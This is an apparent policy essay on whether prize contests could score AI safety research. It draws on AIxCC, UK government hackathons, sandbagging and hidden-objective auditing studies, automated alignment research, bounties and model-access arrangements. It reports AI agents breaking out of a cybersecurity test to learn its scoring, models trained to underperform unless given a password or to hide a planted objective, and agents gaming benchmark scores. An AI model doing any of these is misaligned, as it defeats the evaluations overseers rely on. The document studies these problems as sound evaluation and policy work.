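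The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage charges, or about £32 each. That is far less than OpenAI or the AIxCC teams spent per flaw, but the figures are not comparable, because a finding could be something officials already knew about and had protected against, and the £13,000 excludes the cost of the staff who checked each result.

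Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* said that the government had found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities. The official account says only that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. It does not say how many of the 407 these were.

The exercise was valuable to the departments because it uncovered a flaw that would have let an outsider run code on the system that handled updates to an important digital service. It revealed little about the models, because nobody knew how many flaws the code contained and the organisers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how a team used it. If a team found nothing, the cause could have been a weak model, a badly designed tool or code with few flaws.

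It also did not test the main safety questions, which are whether the same model would help a criminal find those flaws and whether it would go beyond its instructions while searching. The centre plans a second phase with more departments and with private code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise, a two-week sprint on AISI's own cloud systems.

| Event | What was under test | Who set the problem | Who scored | What the organisers released |
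|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2019 to 2025 | Detectors of hidden triggers in models | NIST and partner laboratories | NIST, by machine | Models, datasets, leaderboard and final report |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Eight companies' language models | Three non-government groups | Human judges | A report, with data shared with US officials |
| Agent contest, 2025 | 22 models acting as agents | Gray Swan and AISI | An AI judge, with appeals to government experts | Results, with the leaderboard for the attacks kept private |
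| Follow-up, late 2025 | 13 models acting as agents | Gray Swan, AISI and AI companies | Programs and an AI judge | Testing software and 95 attacks, with full data for both governments |
| British hackathons, 2026 | Government software | Government Cyber Coordination Centre | No common score, with officials checking findings | A summary of methods and results |

### The American plan for a hackathon

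In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which made two proposals related to a DARPA-style contest. The first was a hackathon in which the best people in American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments would organise it with CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners. The second was a research programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on understanding how models work, controlling them and making them resistant to attack.

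The plan did not say either would offer prizes. By early December 2026 neither appears to have produced a public contest, and there seems to be no new prize law for AI safety. The bills before Congress would create a regulator instead, and the Pentagon's authority to run a prize on detecting AI-generated content has expired.

The contests with Gray Swan are the closest match to the proposed hackathon, but they did not begin because of the plan. The American centre joined the first one three months before the plan came out. A private company ran the contests, and they were open to the public rather than aimed at universities. In its account of the second contest, CAISI does not connect it with the plan.

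DARPA may be doing some of the proposed research without a contest. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that DARPA and IARPA were looking to continue TrojAI's work in other programmes, which they did not name. TrojAI shows that an agency can get planted flaws, hidden test sets and a public leaderboard through ordinary contracts.

The cost of prizes is unlikely to have held the hackathon back. The whole prize pool for the 2025 agent contest was less than 2% of CAISSI's annual budget. That excludes the cost of writing the scenarios, running the website and judging the entries, for which the centre would need a partner like Gray Swan or its own staff.

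## Whether the safety of an AI model can be scored

DARPA's cyber contests had known answers that a machine could check. Scoring was also easier because the software being examined, such as Nginx, runs the same code whether or not anyone is testing it.

Few questions about an AI model's safety have all of these advantages. How far a question falls short depends on whether it concerns a safeguard, a dangerous ability or a harmful tendency.

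### Safeguards that fail

A tester can demonstrate that a safeguard failed by showing the forbidden answer, but it is harder to decide whether the answer does any harm. A model that explains how to pick a lock may be helping a burglar or a locksmith's apprentice. A model may also agree to a forbidden request and then produce nonsense. A program that only looks for refusals would record this as a failure even though the answer was useless.

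*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes several ways that safety benchmarks score models. Some apply a fixed rule, such as comparing the answer with a known one. Others use a second language model to grade the answer or the transcript of a longer interaction. A fixed rule is the closest of these to checking whether a program crashed. A grading model makes mistakes, and an entrant who learns what it scores highly can write answers to suit it.

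An organiser can sometimes check whether a specific event happened instead of judging whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has access to an invented patient record that contains a random code. If the code appears in a message to another patient, a text search can prove the leak, much as four secret bytes proved an attack in CGC. The second Gray Swan contest used programs to check for forbidden actions in a similar way. This method works for leaks, deleted files and unauthorised payments, but an expert has to read the answer to identify bad medical advice or help with a weapon.

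### Dangerous abilities

A test result gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Breaking into a test computer proves that the model can do it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the instructions may have been poor, the tools inadequate or the time too short. AIxCC's organisers could accept a lower bound because they were rewarding what the systems achieved, whereas a safety tester usually wants to know what a model cannot do.

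A model might also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at AISI, tested whether people could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which it trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

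A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some normal models, so the team still could not tell the two kinds apart. But a tester who wants to know what a model can do does not need to know why its first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way to remove possible sandbagging.

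The method needs a correct example, so somebody must already be able to do the task, and training on examples from other tasks did not work. A password may also be easier to get around than a model's own reasons for underperforming. The experiment used one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice game, so it can't give a reliable detection rate.

A model that shows its full ability only when given a password would be useful in a prize competition. The organisers could use the password to measure what the model can do, then award the prize to whoever got the model closest to that score without it. A computer could do all the scoring.

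### Harmful tendencies

Suppose a test is meant to detect whether a model lies to its users when lying helps it finish a task. A false statement may be an ordinary mistake, and a thousand truthful statements may mean either that the model does not lie or that lying would not have helped it in the test.

A tester can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often a model lies. If a model lies in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no lies in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 conversations without a lie, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still lie in nearly 1,000 of them.

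Even that bound assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it was to tell real use from the coding tests run by Petri, a program that converses with a model to provoke bad behaviour. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The added realism made no significant difference to how often the models cheated, which is mildly reassuring, but the tests were still far from passing as real work.

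Some models recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test, apparently to learn how its scoring worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Searching for planted misbehaviour

Researchers have no answer key for tendencies that arise naturally in a model, so they have trained models to misbehave in known ways and asked others to identify the misbehavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind.

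Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. Marks and colleagues gave their model invented documents about 52 odd biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained their model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

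People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were essential. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

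Another of their agents found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

Whether a test detects a planted objective depends heavily on how the objective was planted. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the Marks model from Llama, an openly downloadable model. Two unusual ways of prompting had exposed information about the original's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the copy.

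Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests, into four versions of a model, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

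With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and with the best tool it succeeded in 58%. The tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. But these averages hide a large difference between the models:

| How the researchers trained the model | Average success across tools |
|---|---|
| On documents describing the behaviour, then with the weaker training against confessing | 51.3% |
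| On conversations showing the behaviour, then with the stronger training against confessing | 22.2% |

On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A contest that used only the easier group would have awarded prizes to tools that hardly help with the harder one. Nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble more.

### Why planted cases may mislead

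AIxCC had a partial check on its planted flaws, because the same systems also found zero-days, which nobody had planted. Auditing tools have also had some success in finding behaviour that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues report that their agent brought out a tendency in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other tendencies the agent missed.

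Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that develops naturally. Training a model briefly for one purpose changes a small part of its internal workings, and researchers can sometimes read the change directly. A tendency that developed over all of training might be spread across more of the model.

Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to write out a plan that an investigator could read. A model that decided to underperform by reasoning about its situation might reveal its plan in that reasoning, but it might also adapt to the investigation and be harder to catch. So an organiser who gets a success rate of 60% on planted cases can't simply assume a lower rate for real ones, because the true rate could be higher.

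The answer key may also be incomplete. The AuditBench models kept whatever faults Llama already had, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it, as happened to some detectors in TrojAI.

Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. An organiser is unlikely to plant these failures, though they may be the ones a government most wants to hear about.

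### Research that a machine can score

A sponsor might instead pay for research that makes models safer. AI agents are already good at this where the goal is a number.

Chen and colleagues gave agents ten well-known failures to reduce, including deception, flattering agreement with the user and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes at a time. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

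(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark got a total of zero. For example, a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 0, although its ordinary average would be 33%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

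The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task. On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over only when the agents had worked on several benchmarks rather than one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure also includes some luck, since it was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure.

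An earlier experiment had a similar result. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between training this way and training on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

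Both experiments had the features that made AIxCC work, and entrants exploited the scoring here too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, also reports brazen cheating, and that agents often raised the score without achieving the purpose of the task.

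### Research that people have to judge

Much safety research has no numerical score. It may consist of deciding which risks matter, or of arguing that a set of tests is enough. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well people and models judge proposals for this sort of work.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals and ten safety researchers scored them, with four researchers for each proposal. In their first judgments of which of two proposals was better, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when pairs of researchers had discussed the proposals and the researcher whose judgment was being checked was strongly confident.

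For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that answer 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The 77% measures agreement with the experts, because nobody carried out the research proposals to see which were good. Even a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

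The experts also worked quickly. A reader's comment on *TASTE* put the time at about ten minutes per proposal. The published schedule supports this, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for 15 proposals, in five groups of three. More time might reduce the 17% of disagreements in the discussions that came from somebody misreading the proposal. It would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what matters.

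If a prize jury worked like this, its choice between two decent entries would be nearly random. A real contest would probably do better, because its entries would vary more in quality than proposals that one model wrote and the organisers had already filtered. But second and third place in AIxCC were close, and their order did not depend on who was judging.

Poor judgment could do more damage than wasting a prize. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a model is safe, even if none of the agents meant to deceive anyone. They note that agents share training data and methods, so their errors would be related, and that human researchers share biases too. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent,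 all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the tests share one mistaken assumption, the figure could be as high as 10%.

### Two judged prizes

Two contests from 2022 show what happened when sponsors offered prizes for safety research and people chose the winners.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wanted a training method that would make a model honestly report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, a model that manages a factory might work out that a sensor is broken but have learned to report whatever the sensor shows. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that could handle every counterexample ARC had already described. This was an unusually clear standard for a theoretical question, but a method could meet it and still fail on counterexamples nobody had raised yet.

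The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had underestimated how often different people would propose the same thing. Economists expect this kind of duplicated effort from prizes.

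The contest did not solve the problem, which Chen and colleagues still cited in 2026 as an example of research that is hard to supervise. It may have done more to find researchers. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Sam Marks as the winner of the largest early award, $20,000. Marks later led the experiment with the hidden objective, though he might have entered the field anyway.

The Inverse Scaling Prize combined automated testing with human judgment. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since they usually do better. The organisers could measure this by running each task on models of different sizes, including some that entrants had not been able to test. People then had to judge whether the task was important.

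*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 awards, all of them third prizes. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organisers found no robust, major problem of long-term relevance to justify the grand prize. I think this favours human judges, because under a formula that measured only the trend, the steepest decline would have won the full amount, however trivial the task.

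One winning task asked models to complete a famous quotation with a different ending, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Another tested a simple logical inference, but a reader pointed out that the correct answer always seemed to be "yes", so a model could get full marks by agreeing with everything.

Some of the trends did not last. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the contest closed, reversed the decline on one winning task. *Inverse Scaling* credits the winning datasets, which the organisers released, with helping researchers discover that such trends can change direction as models grow. That finding was useful, though nearly the opposite of what the prize was meant to find. Another winning task dealt with prompt injection, which has since become one of the main security problems of AI agents, so the judges were right to think it mattered.

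Neither contest had a control group, so they provide little evidence about the effects of judged prizes. They do show that a few hundred thousand dollars can attract many entries on an abstract question, and that the sponsor may then want to pay the full prize for few of them.

### Which problems a contest could score today

Optimists can reply that DARPA scored only a narrow class of flaws that a machine could check, not the security of software as a whole, and still got useful tools. Similarly, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) argues that automating safety research on well-specified problems is already practical.

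Several problems are now specific enough for a contest:

| Task for entrants | What the organiser knows | How to score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an ability that a model has been trained to hide | The model's score with the password | Ordinary test scores | Natural sandbagging may be harder to undo |
| Identify a behaviour planted in a model | The behaviour | A language model compares guesses with the answer | Natural behaviour may look different |
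| Detect a hidden trigger | Which models have one | Compare each verdict with the answer | Covers only triggers the organiser imagined |
| Make an agent take a forbidden action | The rule | A program inspects what the agent did | Failed attacks do not show that the agent is safe |
| Reduce a known failure without harming ability | Scores on unseen benchmarks | Fixed rules and AI graders | Covers only failures that have benchmarks |
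| Train a strong model under a weaker one's guidance | The correct answers | Share of the gap recovered | Real uses may have no correct answers to check |

The first of these is the closest to AIxCC, since the answer is a number and needs no judge. Identifying planted behaviour is closer to what governments worry about, but a judge has to decide whether a guess such as "the model is too agreeable" matches the answer "it defers to users even when they are wrong". AuditBench allowed ten guesses, which makes a vague entry more likely to succeed. A prize should probably allow fewer guesses and penalise wrong ones.

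All six tasks score a method or a tool. None scores the safety of a frontier model, and a sponsor that advertised such a score would be claiming more than the tests can support. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because DARPA's contests were meant to produce better ways to find flaws in software, and they did not certify Nginx as secure either.

A more serious objection is that scored tasks may draw effort away from unscored ones. Companies already have agents that can work on a benchmark for about $4 an hour, by Chen and colleagues' estimate, so a prize for raising a benchmark score might pay for work that was about to become cheap anyway. Building a good test is harder to automate. A sponsor could therefore pay for new cases of planted behaviour that existing tools fail to solve, if the entrant can prove the behaviour is there.

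The best test cases would be natural faults that a developer discovered only after months of use, because the answer would be known without anyone having planted the fault. But once a developer publishes such a fault, it may enter later models' training data. AIxCC's organisers had the same problem with well-known flaws. The organiser would therefore need unpublished faults and the models that have them, which only the AI companies have at present.

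## What AI companies gave, and what safety testing would ask of them

Four AI companies helped DARPA with AIxCC, but they gave up little to do so. In a contest on the safety of frontier models, the government would ask the same companies for things they guard closely, and the results could embarrass them.

### What the companies gave to AIxCC

According to DARPA, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 for each of the seven finalists. Each finalist therefore received $150,000 in credits, for a total of $1.05 million. For the semifinal, each company had also given every team $5,000 in credits, and Microsoft had given credits for its Azure cloud. Microsoft also advised the organisers and the teams.

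News reports give other amounts. Sabin (2025) wrote in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security* that each of the four companies provided more than $1 million. Virtualization Review (2025) gave $1 million as the total for all four, which is close to DARPA's sum. Sabin probably mistook the combined gift for each company's share. Even if all 42 semifinal teams received their $5,000, one company's gifts would have totalled only $560,000. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft also gave $350,000, but DARPA names only the other three companies.

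Zhang and colleagues report that each finalist had $50,000 in model credits for the final, a third of what DARPA's figures imply. The most likely explanation is that $50,000 was the spending limit for the scored round, while the donations also covered the months of development before it. According to Carney's slides, the seven teams together spent $82,000 on language models in that round, less than a quarter of the $350,000 they could have spent.

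The three donations equal less than 4% of the prize money, and credits presumably cost a company less than their face value. Google's expertise may have been worth more. Its engineers helped the organisers design the challenges and the contest framework, and built their own system to try out the example challenge (Google, 2024).

### Why giving was easy

The companies lent products they already sold to the public. According to Trail of Bits, semifinal teams could use only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so dozens of skilled teams spent months learning to build on those companies' products. The flaws they searched for were in other people's software, and if a system missed one in Wireshark, the audience blamed the team that built the system.

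Donors risked little worse than having no team choose their models. Carney's slides list the three models that each finalist used most. OpenAI's models took 13 of those 21 places, Anthropic's took eight, and Google's took none, although Google had given as much as the others.

In a safety contest, every successful entry would expose a fault in a donor's own product. Help like Google's with AIxCC would then create a conflict of interest, because a company that helps write the tests can steer them away from weaknesses it knows about or train its model to pass them. DARPA barred its corporate partners from entering AIxCC, but that rule would not solve this problem, since the company's model would be tested whether or not its staff competed.

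The organiser would also have less bargaining power. If OpenAI had withdrawn from AIxCC, the teams could have switched to Claude. Only Anthropic can supply Claude for a test of Claude, so it could decide which version to provide, for how long, and what the organiser may publish. The general prize law bars agencies from giving donors special consideration in return for money, but in a safety contest access to the model would be worth more than money.

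Some groups that run tests also take money from AI companies. AI Village helped to organise the 2023 DEF CON event, where Google's models were among the targets. A year later Google gave the group $10,000, according to Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. The sum is too small to suggest that Google got anything in return, but a group that relies on many such gifts might hesitate to offend its donors.

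An agency could limit the conflict by paying the prizes itself, having people without ties to the companies choose the tests, and setting the rules for publication before anyone sees a result. Testing several rivals' models at once, as the Gray Swan contests did, also helps because a company that refuses to take part stands out.

### What entrants might need

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to train it further. White-box access lets testers fully inspect and change the model's internal state. Each step up makes the results more reliable but increases the risk of a leak.

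| What the entrant gets | What it makes possible | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | Testing the safeguards that customers meet | Bad publicity |
| A version without safeguards | Measuring what the model can do when it does not refuse | Misuse by an entrant, and possible lawsuits |
| Internal activations and further training | Restoring hidden abilities and looking for signs of deception | Clues to how the company built the model |
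| The weights | Any test, repeated as often as the entrant likes | A copy that the company can't recall |
| An unreleased model | Finding faults before the public meets them | Delay, and news of its plans reaching rivals |

**Ordinary access** requires little from the company, but a tester who gets no answer to a dangerous question may not know whether the model was unable to answer or refused to. It may also leave out the abilities that matter most. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. During that initial period, an outsider with an ordinary account could not have tested those abilities.

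**A version without safeguards** removes this ambiguity, but it will also help a criminal. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious tester who uses it to carry out a cyberattack. A contest can require its entrants to waive their own claims, but the victim of such an attack could still sue the company. The company also takes a legal risk when an honest tester finds a problem, because it can no longer say it did not know about it.

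**Internal access** threatens trade secrets. Some interfaces show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and testers can use those probabilities to work out details such as the model's size. With activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a question) and gradients (which show how changing each parameter would change the output), a skilled attacker might reconstruct parts of the model itself. But several of the best tests need internal access. Taylor and colleagues' experiment, for example, restored hidden abilities by training the models further.

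The company can keep the model on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled interface, or bring the testers on site. Charnock and colleagues also list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of every action and supervised reading rooms. They think these measures could probably contain the risks, though much of their evidence on the deepest kinds of testing comes from models that anyone can download.

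**The weights** are the parameters that make up the model, so anyone who gets a copy of them has the model. The risk of a leak grows with the number of teams given a copy. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7% with seven teams and 34% with 42, the number in the AIxCC semifinal. The 1% is invented, but no company would accept a risk anywhere near 34% for its best model.

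**An unreleased model** is the most useful kind to test because the company can still fix it or hold it back, but testers have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods and find mainly the obvious problems. The AIxCC finalists had a year to prepare, longer than any company is likely to delay a launch.

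### Who gets access now

Governments have the deepest access to AI companies' models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to earlier partnerships it had renegotiated. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

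An executive order of June 2026 added a second route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies will use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities, then ask participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to each one before releasing it to "trusted partners". The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody has published the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

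In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its voluntary terms include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. An audit is a poor substitute for a prize in one respect, because the company being audited usually picks the auditor.

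Company bounties come closer to prizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five forbidden biology questions. Testers had to apply or be invited, and a nondisclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic has run a bounty on safety filters before putting them into use. It also invites security researchers to report ways of getting its Fable 5 model to give forbidden help with cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have no agreed scale for how serious such a failure is, so a researcher cannot easily dispute the company's assessment.

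| Arrangement | Who does the testing | What they can test | Open to strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | US government evaluators | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | No |
| AISI tests before release | AISI staff | Unreleased models | No |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Vetted or invited testers | Safeguards of named models | By application |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 reports | Security researchers | Safeguards of a released model | Apparently yes |
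| Gray Swan contests | Anyone | Models acting as agents in simulated workplaces | Yes |

Strangers can thus test safeguards from the outside, but deeper access goes to people the company or the government already knows, while a prize is supposed to reach people neither of them knows.

Uninvited testers also run a legal risk. Stanford HAI describes a study of seven leading developers which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies restrict such research in their terms of service, and companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard promise for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI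 testing*. The promise binds only companies that choose to make it, but a government contest could require every participating company to give it in writing to all entrants.

### When publishing helps

The open release that DARPA required for AIxCC carried some risk, because attackers can also use the systems to search for flaws. But the code being searched is public, and its maintainers can repair the flaws the systems find.

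Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made a very different choice in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They then restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Yet less than five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks on cryptography. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers gained nothing immediate from reading about them, while cryptographers could avoid building on a weak design.

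The December weaknesses are in mathematics that working systems rely on, and the remedy is to move those systems to new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely be slower. Publishing the methods now would give attackers months to use them. The companies do not expect secrecy to last, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy is therefore useful only if organisations use the time to move their systems.

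The same reasoning applies to faults in AI models. If someone tricks a closed model into giving forbidden help, the company can sometimes block the trick for all users at once, and the tester can then safely publish it. Other weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. Every model in the 2025 agent contest failed repeatedly, and publishing thousands of working attacks would have helped criminals long before it helped customers. Nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model, but a new trick adds less danger because a skilled user can already train the safeguards away.

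Testing tools also differ in how risky they are to release. A program that writes attacks on safeguards is as useful to a criminal as to a tester, and only the model's developer can fix the weaknesses it finds. A program that looks for hidden objectives in a model has little criminal use. DARPA needed only one release rule, but a sponsor of safety testing could require immediate release of tools that look for hidden objectives and delay or restrict the release of tools that write attacks.

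Secrecy keeps the public from checking Anthropic and OpenAI's assurance that the weaknesses are no immediate threat, and keeps a losing team from challenging a score it can't see. It would also discourage entrants who want publicity or publications. An organiser can reduce these problems by publishing the rules, the scoring program and every team's results, and holding back only the attacks that still work.

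### Open-weight models as the target

The simplest contest would use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The organisers would not need any company's permission, every entrant would have full access to the weights, and researchers could reproduce the results years later. The organisers could also plant faults in the models, as AuditBench did.

But the models that worry governments most are closed, and their developers can fairly object that a result on someone else's model reveals little about theirs. This objection is weaker for tests of abilities, because by AISI's measure the best open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. A final that used the newest open model would test roughly what the leading companies had sold half a year before. Organisers would have to change the target during the contest, because a model chosen at the start of a two-year programme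 would be badly out of date by the end.

The objection seems much stronger for tendencies, since some auditing methods failed on the Llama copy of Anthropic's model. A sponsor could ask companies to run the winning tools on their closed models, but until the companies did, nobody should assume that the tools work on those models.

Entrants might also finish the contest with a dangerous model. If the task were to restore a model's hidden skill at making weapons, every successful team would have a model with that skill. The organisers can avoid this and still test the same method by hiding a harmless ability, such as mathematics.

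### Vetted entrants in a government facility

A government could instead bring a closed model into a secure building and admit teams that had passed a background check. The CAISI agreements already allow something close to this for officials. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would examine.

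Vetting would exclude many of the people a prize is meant to find. A student abroad or a lawyer from Melbourne is unlikely to get a security clearance. The agency could have hired most of those who do get one under a contract, which weakens the case for holding a contest.

The agency could let anyone compete in a first round on open models, then vet only the best teams during the months before the final.

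A better answer is for entrants to submit software and for the organisers to run it, as NIST did in TrojAI. Entrants would then have no direct access to the closed model. The organisers would have to inspect the submitted programs and report little beyond a score, because a hostile program could otherwise hide stolen information in its output. With so little feedback, teams could not see why a tool had failed, which would make debugging very hard. Rehearsals on an open model would help, as AIxCC's unscored rounds did.

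Getting access to the model is the harder problem. Companies in the United States currently submit models for government testing voluntarily, and a company that allows private tests may refuse a public ranking against its rivals. An agency could start by publishing only the ranking of the tools, which is what it needs to award the prize.

### Prizes for tools instead of findings

Most bounties pay for a finding, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard. AIxCC paid for systems that could find flaws repeatedly, and a safety contest could do the same. The organisers would score each tool on models with known faults, and the companies would later run the winning tools on their own models. Entrants would not need to see a company's weights or its embarrassing results.

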